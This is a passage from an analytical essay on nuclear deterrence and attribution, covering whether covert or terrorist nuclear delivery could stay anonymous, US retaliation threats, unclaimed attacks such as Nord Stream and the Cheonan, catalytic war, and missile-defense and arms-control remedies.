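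The best-known evidence on the first number comes from *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013), which examines whether a government could give a terrorist group a nuclear weapon and stay anonymous. There has been no nuclear terrorist attack, so Lieber and Press used records of conventional ones. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, the data covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008.

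| Attacks | Share traced to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| All attacks | 40% to 45% |
| Attacks that killed up to 4 people | 40% |
| Attacks that killed about 100 people or more | 73% |
| Attacks that killed 10 or more people in the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

The overall rate comes from Leah's 2013 review of the article in *Article Review 25*, and the rate for the smallest attacks comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). Lieber and Press say the rate rises because governments put more effort into solving attacks that kill more people. A nuclear explosion in a city would therefore set off a larger investigation than any in the data.

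The 97% is based on only 37 attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86% by a standard calculation. That would still be far above the 50% in the example.

After identifying the terrorists, the victim would also want to know who had armed them. Lieber and Press (2013) argued in *The Sham of All Fears* that this would be easy, because a government would give a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, and investigators would already know about the relationship. Most groups with a state sponsor had just one, and Pakistan was the only state sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The set of sponsors can change, and the United States put North Korea back on its official list of state sponsors in 2017.

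Both men thought the American debate paid too much attention to nuclear forensics. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, governments usually solve terrorist attacks through intercepted phone calls, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. The United States had firmly identified al-Qaeda as the group behind the September 11 attacks well before al-Qaeda claimed them.

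### Whether this applies to governments

A state that smuggled in its own weapon with its own agents would have no terrorist partner for investigators to find. Terrorists also often want credit for their attacks. One reader of *The Sham of All Fears* asked how many of the attributions rested on the groups' own admissions. If many did, the 97% figure would be too high for an attacker that meant to stay silent.

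The list of suspects would be much shorter, though, since most of the nine nuclear powers are American allies or partners. A country whose missiles could no longer get through American defenses would also have an obvious motive to deliver a weapon some other way. Investigators might therefore begin with two or three suspects, whereas a terrorism investigation might begin with dozens.

A short list gives investigators a strong suspicion, but not proof. Lieber and Press counted Iran as a sponsor of al-Qaeda because doing so worked against their own argument, though Press called it a close call because experts disagreed about the links. Counting Iran was a sound choice for a study, but scholars were still debating who had sponsored al-Qaeda more than a decade after September 11, even though it was the most closely investigated terrorist group in the world.

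Leah found *The Sham of All Fears* persuasive on the whole, but pointed out that nuclear material might come from an individual instead of a state. She gave the example of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. Another reader pointed to security services that act partly on their own. He thought that some part of Pakistan's security services had probably sheltered Osama bin Laden, and that the United States had punished Pakistan very little. A government might therefore attack and then blame a rogue faction.

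Press answered by imagining an adviser who proposes this plan to Iran's supreme leader, and predicted that the adviser would be hanged. He argued that a leader too cautious to attack openly would not risk his country on the hope that his enemies would believe an excuse and show mercy. This argument is convincing for a leader who plans to use the excuse, but it doesn't cover a faction that acts without its leader's knowledge. Press agreed that this danger existed but said it was different from the deliberate transfer he and Lieber had studied.

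Effective missile defense would undermine one step in their reasoning. They assumed that a leader who didn't care about retaliation would attack directly, using missiles or, for targets out of range, special forces, so giving a weapon to terrorists would make sense only for a leader who expected to remain anonymous. If a shield stopped the missiles, a government might choose smuggling because nothing else would reach the target, whether or not it hoped to remain anonymous. The 97% figure would matter little to such a government, and only fear of retaliation could restrain it.

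### Why some threats would backfire

In 2008 the United States was threatening to punish governments whose nuclear weapons or material reached terrorists, whether they had given them away or lost them. *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (Levi, 2008) argued that making this threat against most countries was a mistake. In 2004 Levi had argued in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Issues in Science and Technology) that some technical innovation could make deterrence useful against nuclear terrorism, but in 2008 he wrote that his conclusions had changed in important ways.

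Levi's main objection was that the threat would discourage governments from reporting a theft. If Russian officials discovered that a weapon was missing, an immediate warning would give other countries the best chance of finding it. But if the United States had promised to punish Russia for any attack with a stolen Russian weapon, Russia could escape punishment only if nobody traced the weapon back to it, and a warning would reveal where the weapon came from. Levi wanted the United States and its allies to publicly rule out retaliating against a country for an attack with a weapon stolen from it.

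He also thought the threat would add little. Russia and Pakistan already had a stronger reason to guard their stockpiles, because terrorists might use a stolen weapon on Moscow or Islamabad. And nobody would believe that the United States would attack Russia over a theft, so the chance of retaliation in the condition was close to zero however good the investigation.

Levi made an exception for North Korea, because he thought its leaders might sell a weapon if they did not fear retaliation. The United States would probably never be certain that a weapon was North Korean, and it would almost never learn for certain whether the country's leaders had approved the transfer. A threat to retaliate only when it was sure of both would be nearly worthless. He therefore recommended that the United States announce that the president might act on strong but imperfect evidence, and that it would hold North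 Korea responsible for unauthorized transfers too.

But he wanted the United States to limit its retaliation to conventional strikes on military and industrial targets and leave the government in place. North Korea might already have handed over other weapons, and leaders who expected to be overthrown would have no reason to help find them. He also proposed a milder penalty if the authorities stopped a plot in time, so that a government that discovered a loss would gain by reporting it.

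Levi's argument about further weapons applies even more strongly to a state that hides its own weapons. After one smuggled bomb went off, the victim would have to consider whether another was hidden in a second city. Missile defense would make the victim less afraid of a missile counterstrike and so more likely to retaliate, even against Russia. Levi thought an attack on Russia implausible, presumably because of its arsenal. Fear of a second hidden bomb would make retaliation less likely, but it might also make the victim want to destroy the attacking government quickly, before it could order another detonation.

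### Vela, the Cheonan and Nord Stream

Governments have often had to decide how to respond to an attack or explosion that nobody admitted to. Three such cases turned out very differently from September 11.

| Event | Deaths | Who got the blame | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash recorded by the Vela satellite, 1979 | None known | No country, officially | Nothing |
| Sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan, 2010 | 46 | North Korea, which denies it | Sanctions, no military retaliation |
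| Explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines, 2022 | None | Russia at first, then a group of Ukrainians; both governments deny it | A criminal trial, which opened in 2026 |
| Attacks of September 11, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | Al-Qaeda, before it claimed them | The United States went to war in Afghanistan within a month |

Scientists were still looking for evidence about the Vela flash some forty years later. One study used old measurements from the thyroid glands of Australian sheep and found levels of radioactive iodine consistent with grazing under fallout from a small nuclear test. According to The National Interest, most people who have studied the flash believe it was a secret test, but the sheep study is controversial and no government has admitted responsibility. Nobody was hurt, so no country had much reason to press for an answer.

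South Korea had a much stronger reason in March 2010, when an explosion broke the Cheonan in two and killed 46 people. An investigation by experts from several countries concluded in May that a North Korean torpedo had sunk it. No other country could plausibly have done so. South Korea cut off most trade with the North but did not strike back. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and a military reply might have started a war that killed far more people. The chance of identification was close to 1 and the chance of military retaliation close to 0, so North Korea lost little by being the obvious culprit.

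The National Interest also concluded from the case that even a denial hardly anyone believes can give hesitant governments a reason to stay out. NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, which assumes they agree on who attacked. If Russia denied a nuclear strike on a NATO country, or blamed somebody else, some members might use the doubt to avoid their obligation. Clear forensic evidence would make this harder.

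The Nord Stream investigation shows that careful attribution can take a long time and reach an unexpected conclusion. On September 26, 2022, explosions under the Baltic Sea ruptured pipelines built to carry Russian gas to Germany. Many observers in the West blamed Moscow, and Russia accused American and British intelligence services. German investigators came to suspect a group of Ukrainians. According to ABC News' *A former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over sabotage of Nord Stream* (2026), prosecutors think the group wanted to stop the gas permanently so that Russia could not use the revenue to pay for its war.

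Italian police arrested the alleged ringleader, Serhii Kuznietsov, in 2025, nearly three years after the explosions. He became the first person to face trial over the sabotage when his case opened in Hamburg on October 14, 2026, according to *Trial defence says Russia used Nord Stream pipelines as 'weapon'* (2026). His lawyers asked the court to end the trial, arguing that he was still a serving soldier, that Ukrainian law obliged him to keep military secrets, and that Germany could not convict a man who was not free to speak. The judges refused, ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026) reported on October 27. Police in Croatia arrested a second suspect in August, and he has applied for asylum there to avoid extradition.

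A conviction would still not settle whether the Ukrainian state ordered the attack. Investigators have looked into the possible role of its security agencies, and President Zelenskyy denies any involvement. German ministers have declined to comment during the trial, and they have reason to be cautious. Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026) suggested that the trial could test the support Berlin has given Ukraine since 2022.

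None of the three unclaimed events resembles the destruction of a city, and two of them killed nobody. They fit Lieber and Press's finding that governments work harder on attacks that kill more people. September 11 is a better guide to how an American president would behave. Leah, following Lieber and Press, cites the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that the United States punishes states it connects with terrorism. But Iraq had no part in the September 11 attacks, so that war is evidence of American resolve, not of accuracy in assigning blame. This matters because a threat deters only if leaders think that holding back will keep them safer.

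### What the United States has threatened

American presidents and their officials have said for two decades that they will hold governments accountable for helping nuclear terrorists, but they have changed which governments they mean and how strongly they hint at nuclear retaliation.

| Date | Statement | Who would be accountable | What it suggested about retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | President Bush, after North Korea's first nuclear test | North Korea, if it transferred weapons or material | Nothing specific |
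| February 2008 | Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser | Any state or group "supporting or enabling" terrorists who sought weapons of mass destruction | "Overwhelming force", mentioned just beforehand |
| 2018 | The Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review | Any state or group that helped terrorists to get or use nuclear devices | Possibly nuclear |

Levi thought Hadley had widened the policy by extending it from North Korea to everyone and by leaving room to punish a state that had merely lost a weapon. Senator Joe Biden had already called in 2007 for holding countries responsible if they willfully neglected the security of their stockpiles. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* describes the continuing dispute over whether the threat should apply to careless governments, with Pakistan as the main example.

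The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review was the bluntest about nuclear weapons, stating that a terrorist nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would count as an "extreme circumstance", the phrase American officials use for situations in which they might consider using nuclear weapons. That year the administration's strategy on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction explicitly linked attribution with deterrence and promised faster and more accurate forensic work. The equivalent passage in the 2006 counterterrorism strategy had only set the goal of developing the ability to assign responsibility.

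All of these threats concern governments that help terrorists. A government that smuggled in a weapon using its own agents would itself have attacked the United States, and would face an older, simpler threat that applies however the weapon arrives. Hadley repeated that threat in 2008, when he said the United States had long reserved the right to answer the use of weapons of mass destruction with overwhelming force.

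The latest change concerns the kind of retaliation. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that in August 2026 senior officials previewed a review of American nuclear strategy led by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command. They want more options for using small numbers of nuclear weapons in a regional war with Russia or China. Colby said the aim was to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options" in proportion to what was at stake.

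Limited options could make a threat to retaliate for a single smuggled bomb more credible. Suppose an attacker thinks it has a 0.5 chance of being identified. If it expects a 0.3 chance that the United States would then destroy it, a harm it rates at 100, the expected harm is 15. If it instead expects a 0.9 chance of a limited strike, a harm it rates at 40, the expected harm is 18. The milder threat deters slightly more because the attacker thinks the United States is more likely to carry it out. These figures are also invented, and a president who had just lost a city might not feel bound to respond proportionately.

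The review also seems to move away from the kind of missile shield that could drive a rival to smuggle in nuclear weapons. NBC News reported that the review would put less weight on "damage limitation", which means destroying or intercepting an enemy's nuclear forces before they land. Colby said that with nuclear weapons on both sides, neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate". This position is hard to reconcile with Trump's original order for Golden Dome, which called for a defense against Russian and Chinese missiles.

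### Clear threats and vague ones

Officials and analysts have long disagreed about how precise such threats should be. William Perry, defense secretary under President Clinton, wanted "clear, unequivocal statements" that the United States would hold supplier states responsible, according to HuffPost. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2007) argued that countries at risk should plan their reactions carefully but need not announce them.

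A threat can be vague about what the retaliation would be or about how much evidence would trigger it. Vagueness about the retaliation does little harm. In early 2006 President Jacques Chirac warned leaders who might use weapons of mass destruction against France of a "firm and appropriate response", which could be conventional or "of a different kind". An attacker had to allow for a nuclear strike, but France had not committed itself to one that it might not want to carry out.

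Vagueness about the evidence could do more harm. Suppose an attacker expects a 10% chance that investigators will find conclusive proof against it, a 50% chance that they will find strong but incomplete evidence, and a 40% chance that they will find very little. It then expects a 10% chance that the evidence will be sufficient if it believes the United States would act only on proof, but a 60% chance if it believes strong evidence would be enough. With the earlier 0.6 chance of retaliation, its expected risk of punishment rises from 6% to 36%, though the investigators are equally capable in both cases. Leaders tempted to attack are likely to hope that the United States would require proof unless they have been told otherwise.

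Levi accepted that other governments would be more reluctant to share samples of their nuclear material if they thought Washington might start a war on doubtful evidence, and that the evidence would be worse without those samples. He suggested promising that any retaliation would be conventional if attribution was uncertain. He also wanted the United States to agree in advance with Japan, South Korea and China on how strong the evidence against North Korea would have to be. Japan and South Korea would be most exposed to a North Korean counterattack, and a standard they had already accepted would make the American threat more believable.

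Rivals' beliefs about American investigators' abilities may matter more for deterrence than the abilities themselves. Lieber and Press urged officials to stop complaining in public about the gaps in nuclear forensics, since this might convince an enemy that an anonymous attack was feasible. Levi wanted the United States to trace even small seizures of smuggled material and publish the results to build a visible record. Repeated failures would make American investigators look less capable. Some results might also sound uncertain. According to MIT Technology Review, American intelligence reportedly concluded that North Korea was the source of one batch of uranium only by ruling out the other known sources.

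He was equally worried about promising too much. If Americans believed their government could quickly identify any attacker, a president would come under intense pressure to strike back at once, even though the evidence would be weakest in the first days.

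## How covert delivery could start or widen a war

After a covert nuclear attack, a government might feel pressure to strike back before the evidence is in. A government might also go to war because it found a smuggled weapon, believed a false story about one, or mistook a rival's precautions for preparations to attack. None of this is known to have happened with a hidden nuclear weapon, so the evidence comes from partly similar cases. The closest is a 2025 Ukrainian raid that used smuggled conventional weapons against nuclear-capable bombers.

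### A weapon found in peacetime

The owner of a discovered weapon would say that it was there only for retaliation, and would say the same if it were about to attack. The American analysts of 1968 expected Washington to treat a discovery as a warlike act. Whether a government would go further and strike first depends partly on what it would lose either way. If waiting costs nothing when no attack is coming, striking first pays only when

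chance that an attack is coming × loss from waiting and being attacked > loss from striking first

The losses below are invented, on a scale where 100 is the destruction of the country.

| What the government believes after finding one weapon | Loss from waiting and being attacked | Loss from striking first | Striking first pays if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no missile defense | 100 | 80 | 80% |
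| It has an effective shield, and it has found every hidden weapon | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| It has an effective shield, but other weapons are still hidden | 60 | 45 | 75% |

A missile shield reduces a country's losses whether it strikes first or waits to be attacked, but it helps more after a first strike because fewer enemy missiles are left to intercept. A government with a shield could therefore go to war on much weaker suspicion. Fear of other hidden weapons would discourage an attack, since the enemy could detonate them in reply. The danger of war would be greatest if the government found hidden weapons and believed it had found them all.

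The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits this reasoning. Kennedy had six days to deliberate in secret before announcing the blockade, and the Air Force could not promise that bombing would destroy every missile. The Americans also didn't know that Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, which a more confident president might have ordered.

As Kennedy's choice also shows, a government that finds a weapon has options the table leaves out. It can demand the weapon's removal, expose it or bargain over it, and most leaders would probably try one of these first.

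### A claim that nobody can check

A state could also claim to have hidden a weapon when it had not. If the rival believed the claim, the bluffer would run the same risk of attack as a state with a real hidden weapon, but would have no such weapon to use in response. Saddam Hussein ran a similar risk. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran learning how weak Iraq was than about what the United States would do if he kept UN inspectors out. The United States invaded in 2003 partly over weapons that Iraq did not have.

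Someone else could make the claim in a state's name. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, described a 2016 case in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. A website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defense minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. In 2017, someone posted a fake video on Russian social media alleging that an American bomber had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania.

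Neither story caused a crisis. Israel's defense ministry could dismiss the first one because Israel knew what it had and hadn't threatened. A state falsely accused of hiding a bomb would find it harder to disprove the charge, since nobody can search an entire country to prove that no bomb is there. Johnson adds that people can accept a fake even when it is easy to debunk, because they judge it by what they already believe. Leaders in a crisis tend to expect the worst of a rival, so they may believe a fake that confirms their fears.

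### An explosion with no known sender

In the first hours after an unexplained nuclear explosion, a government would not know whether a second bomb or a missile attack was about to follow. It would put its forces on alert and move its leaders to safety. If it was already fighting a conventional war, its enemy would be the obvious suspect.

A smuggled bomb would arguably still leave more room for restraint than a missile attack. When radars show incoming missiles, a president may have only minutes to decide whether to launch silo-based missiles before the enemy destroys them. This makes false warnings dangerous. American computers falsely reported a Soviet attack in 1979, and a Soviet satellite system gave a similar false warning in 1983. A smuggled bomb creates no such deadline, because the explosion is real, the victim's forces are intact, and a submarine can retaliate next month as well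 as today. A victim with secure forces could therefore wait for reliable forensic answers, which may take weeks or months.

The argument is convincing for the United States but much weaker for a country that fears losing its weapons. Johnson thinks the pressure to escalate is greatest on states that have less robust command systems or whose leaders think their survival is at stake, and he names North Korea, Pakistan and India. Fear of a second bomb could also restore the deadline for any country.

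Nor does extra time guarantee a sound decision, as the American invasion of Iraq a year and a half after September 11 showed.

### The wrong country blamed

A long investigation would give other governments and groups time to influence who got the blame. The extreme case is catalytic war, in which a third party sets off a war between two others while staying out of it. In 1970, American analysts asked whether China might use a smuggled weapon to start such a war between the superpowers. Cold War strategists had the same worry about small or new nuclear powers in general, but no such war ever happened.

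Many people consider catalytic war unlikely because terrorists would have trouble getting a nuclear weapon. Johnson argues that a third party may no longer need one to start such a war. In one of his fictional scenarios, a group stages a cyberattack on two rival states so that each blames the other. In another, false reports that one state is moving its mobile missile launchers flood the internet at a tense moment, and its rival cannot tell whether they are true. In a third, hired hackers plant a fake video in a state's intelligence system that shows generals planning a surprise attack. Each scenario ends with a government striking first because it thinks it is about to be attacked.

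These stories show how a catalytic war might begin, but not how likely one is. Johnson acknowledges that software might expose the false launcher reports in time, or that the accused state might privately reassure its rival. A government would also have to attack a nuclear power based on such material, even though its own satellites would presumably show nothing unusual.

An actual explosion would remove that last safeguard, because only the culprit would be in doubt. Forged messages or videos might then do more harm than in peacetime. But the plotter would need a nuclear weapon, so very few governments could attempt this, and it is hard to think of one that would gain enough to justify the risk of being traced.

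Ordinary terrorism has come closer to producing a catalytic war. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and a militant group based in Pakistan claimed the attack. India held Pakistan responsible and bombed a target inside Pakistan 12 days later. Pakistan, which denied any role, shot down an Indian aircraft the next day and captured its pilot. Both governments then de-escalated, and Pakistan returned the pilot. A nuclear explosion would have killed far more people and made de-escalation much harder.

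### Searches that look like preparations for war

A government that believed a rival had hidden a bomb in one of its cities might close ports, ground aircraft, evacuate people and disperse its leaders. A state planning a first strike would take several of the same steps to protect itself against retaliation. The rival would see a country with an effective missile defense moving its people out of danger, and might put its own forces on alert. The first government could then take that alert as proof that the bomb was part of an attack.

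In the early 1980s the KGB, which feared a surprise nuclear attack, told its officers in Western capitals to report signs of one, such as lights burning late in government offices and unusual drives for blood donors. A search for a hidden bomb would produce many signs more alarming than these.

On September 11, 2001, the United States grounded civilian aircraft and raised its forces' alert level. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, later recalled that when she told President Putin about the alert by phone, he answered that Russia was lowering its own and canceling its exercises. The call worked because nobody in Washington suspected Russia. If American officials had been looking for a Russian bomb, they would have had more trouble believing Putin, and he would have had more reason to fear their plans.

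A quiet search avoids alarming the rival, and a government can keep a discovery secret briefly, as Kennedy did for six days in 1962 after learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba. But officials could not close a port or evacuate a city without revealing the search, so they would be risking the lives of people they had not warned.

### Launch authority and alert levels

A bomb hidden in a capital would threaten the people who can order retaliation. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American president alone can order a nuclear launch, as far as the public knows, so the president's death could delay a response until the next leader took charge. They suggest that a government worried about this might give more people the authority to launch. Golden Dome's interceptors couldn't stop a bomb already in Washington, so even the United States would have a reason to delegate.

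Delegating authority to use nuclear weapons makes it less likely that an attack on the leadership would prevent retaliation, which should discourage such attacks. In the late 1950s Eisenhower gave some senior commanders this authority in advance, for use if an attack cut them off from the president, and none of them misused it.

With covert delivery, more people can start a nuclear war by mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine had a nuclear torpedo and no contact with Moscow. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer talked him out of it. If 20 commanders each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance (an invented figure) of firing by mistake in a given crisis, the chance that at least one would do so is about 2%.

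An unexplained explosion could also lead several governments to raise their alert levels, and a false missile warning would then be far more dangerous than in normal times. Pimpale notes that missiles launched from submarines on low, fast paths could cover 2,000 km in about ten minutes, which would leave leaders almost no time to check a warning. Lamb and Grego worry about the defended side too, arguing that a defense designed to hit missiles while their engines burn would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes.

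### Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine used smuggled drones to strike several Russian air bases. The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so the attack hit part of Russia's nuclear deterrent. Accounts of the damage differ widely.

| Whose account | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government | 41 | At least 13 |
| US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
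| Analysts at Jane's, a defense publisher | At least 22 heavily damaged or destroyed | No separate figure |
| Russia's deputy foreign minister | No figure | None |

Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) gives the American estimate, which is the most useful because the United States was not a party to the war and has excellent satellites. Russia claimed it would repair every aircraft, according to Reuters' *Russia says it will repair bombers damaged by Ukraine's drones* (2025), but satellite images show burned-out bombers.

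Ukraine's security service claimed the raid immediately, and President Zelensky called its result "absolutely brilliant" (Meduza, *Untangling Operation Spiderweb*, 2025). The raid could have justified a nuclear response under Russia's published doctrine, which allows nuclear use after attacks on important military sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation (CSIS, *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*). Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces raises the risk "because you don't know what the other side is going to do" (Faulconbridge, *Trump envoy says risk levels 'going way up'*, 2025).

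Putin told Trump by phone that he would have to respond, according to the BBC's *Putin will seek revenge for Ukraine drone attack, warns Trump*. Two days later Russia launched missiles and, by Ukraine's count in a DW report, 407 drones. The attack killed six people and wounded 80, according to TimesLIVE's *Six killed, 80 wounded in intense Russian air attacks on Ukraine* (2025). Russia called the attack a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts", but it had sent 472 drones the night before the raid, so the reprisal was about the same size as the attacks it was already making. CSIS saw no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

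The raid did little to Russia's ability to retaliate. Fabian Hoffmann estimated in Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* that bombers make up about a tenth of the roughly 700 missiles and aircraft that would carry Russia's long-range warheads, so twenty bombers would be about 3% of the total. Russia relies on submarines and mobile missiles for retaliation, and Hoffmann thought that destroying a missile submarine in port would have been a much more serious step. Starchak (2025) adds in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* that Russia had been using the bombers to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine, which made them ordinary targets in a conventional war.

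Russian leaders also seem to care a lot about who is behind an attack. According to CSIS, they have usually played down strikes that Ukraine made with its own drones and reacted more sharply when they saw Western involvement. In November 2024, after Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia, Moscow launched a new nuclear-capable missile with a conventional payload at Ukraine. Trump's assurance to Putin that the United States had no warning of the June raid may therefore have mattered.

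Analysts drew different lessons from the raid. Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council saw it as evidence that strategists exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation after conventional attacks, though he made an exception for the loss of a large part of an arsenal. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, was more troubled. In Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, she noted that Kyiv had attacked even though Moscow had long insisted that such an attack could bring a nuclear response. In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was still saying that Ukraine and NATO had created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. He added that Russia weighed whether a response would be proportionate to the damage (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*).

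Much of this would not apply to a smuggled nuclear weapon. The drones hit parked aircraft, while a nuclear bomb could destroy a city. Russia knew who had attacked it, but Starchak asked how anyone would identify the organizer of a similar raid that nobody claimed. The two countries were already at war, so Russia could respond with more of the strikes it was already making, whereas a victim attacked in peacetime would have to start a war to respond in kind. The losses were also small compared with Russia's arsenal. If North Korea lost ten launchers, it would lose half of the 20 long-range missiles it may soon be able to launch. That would fall within Massa's exception, especially if the remaining missiles faced a missile defense.

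### The years before a defense is finished

A partly built shield could be more dangerous than a finished one or none. The National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025) predicts that Golden Dome will challenge deterrence by retaliation without yet replacing it with deterrence by denial (discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail). While the shield is incomplete, the defended state is still exposed to missiles, and its rivals can see their ability to retaliate shrinking.

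Rivals might decide to act while they still could. The Heritage Foundation (2026) warned that America's adversaries may think they must attack soon, before the American-led side gains the upper hand. It was describing the overall military balance, but a missile shield would add to the same fear. Pimpale similarly thinks a state falling behind in AI could try to sabotage its rival's systems, but only early, because a rival with a large enough lead will already have trained very capable systems. He considers direct attacks on data centers likely to start wars.

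A state that expected to need a hidden nuclear weapon later would be safer placing it before a rival's missile defense was complete, even though it had little immediate need for it. While the state's missiles can still get through, a rival that catches it smuggling has to fear a nuclear counterstrike and may settle for a diplomatic crisis. Once the defense can stop those missiles, discovery could lead to the smuggling state's destruction. Only a government very sure that the defense would work would take the risk of smuggling early, but planners who assume the worst might be that sure.

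The historical record is more reassuring. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s and early 1950s, though it knew its nuclear advantage would shrink. Soviet leaders did not attack after Reagan announced his missile defense program in 1983. They, however, had thousands of warheads and could expect to keep a deterrent for many years, whereas a small nuclear power would have less time and fewer ways to respond.

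### What governments could agree in advance

Most of the proposed remedies aim to keep governments talking and give them better evidence during the first days. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. That promise covers much of the danger described here, but China and North Korea are not parties to it.

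Extending it to China would be a modest step. In October 2026, Reuters' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk* (2026) reported Putin's view that nobody must ever use weapons of mass destruction, and in November he, Trump and Xi reaffirmed that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Such statements don't commit governments to contact each other after an unexplained explosion.

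A phone call denying responsibility helps only if the other side believes it, and shared forensic data could make the denial more credible. If governments deposited samples or measurements of their nuclear material with a trusted body, an innocent state could quickly show that the debris did not match its own material. Data supplied before an attack would be more credible than data a suspect handed over afterwards. Governments resist this because the information could expose how they make their weapons. A hostile state planning to use a smuggled bomb would also have no reason to take part.

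Political disagreements can also hinder joint investigations. Even after the Cheonan investigation blamed North Korea, the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming the attacker. In 2023 Russia asked the council to order an international inquiry into the Nord Stream explosions, but only Russia, China and Brazil voted for it, and the other 12 members abstained. Governments would be more likely to agree on investigators and a standard of evidence if they negotiated before an attack, when none of them was yet a suspect.

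To guard against mistakes inside a government, Johnson recommends that states protect their nuclear systems against cyberattack, add checks to launch procedures, and train people to contain errors. He thinks a promise between states not to attack each other's command systems would help less, because it would not bind terrorists and other third parties. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This would rule out the automatic "dead hand" systems that Goldstein and Salib feared, but the two governments did not agree on any way to verify compliance.

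Declaratory policy, a government's public statements about when and how it would retaliate, could reduce some of the danger cheaply. The United States could promise not to retaliate for an unexplained explosion without strong evidence of who was responsible. Levi suggests a milder penalty for a plot stopped in time, and the United States could offer the same to any state that revealed and removed a hidden weapon. The first promise would reassure an innocent rival, though it might also encourage an attacker who thought the evidence would never be strong enough. Starchak wants future arms control agreements to settle which attacks on nuclear forces would bring a nuclear response. Russia's experience in 2025 suggests keeping that list short, since its rules covered an attack to which it chose not to respond with nuclear weapons.

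Limits on missile defense would address the original motive for smuggling. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap interceptors, satellite constellations or the computing power used for military research, but he doubts that the leading state would sign. He thinks arms control has worked when both sides gave up something similar. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fits this pattern, because in 1972 neither superpower could defend itself against the other.

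The leading state would still benefit from a cap on missile defenses if its shield would otherwise drive rivals to hide weapons in its cities. But the limit is hard to set. A cap that let the United States stop 20 North Korean missiles, but not hundreds of Russian or Chinese ones, would reassure Moscow and Beijing and might be acceptable to Washington. However, North Korea, which has the fewest other ways to retaliate, would have as much reason to consider smuggling as before.
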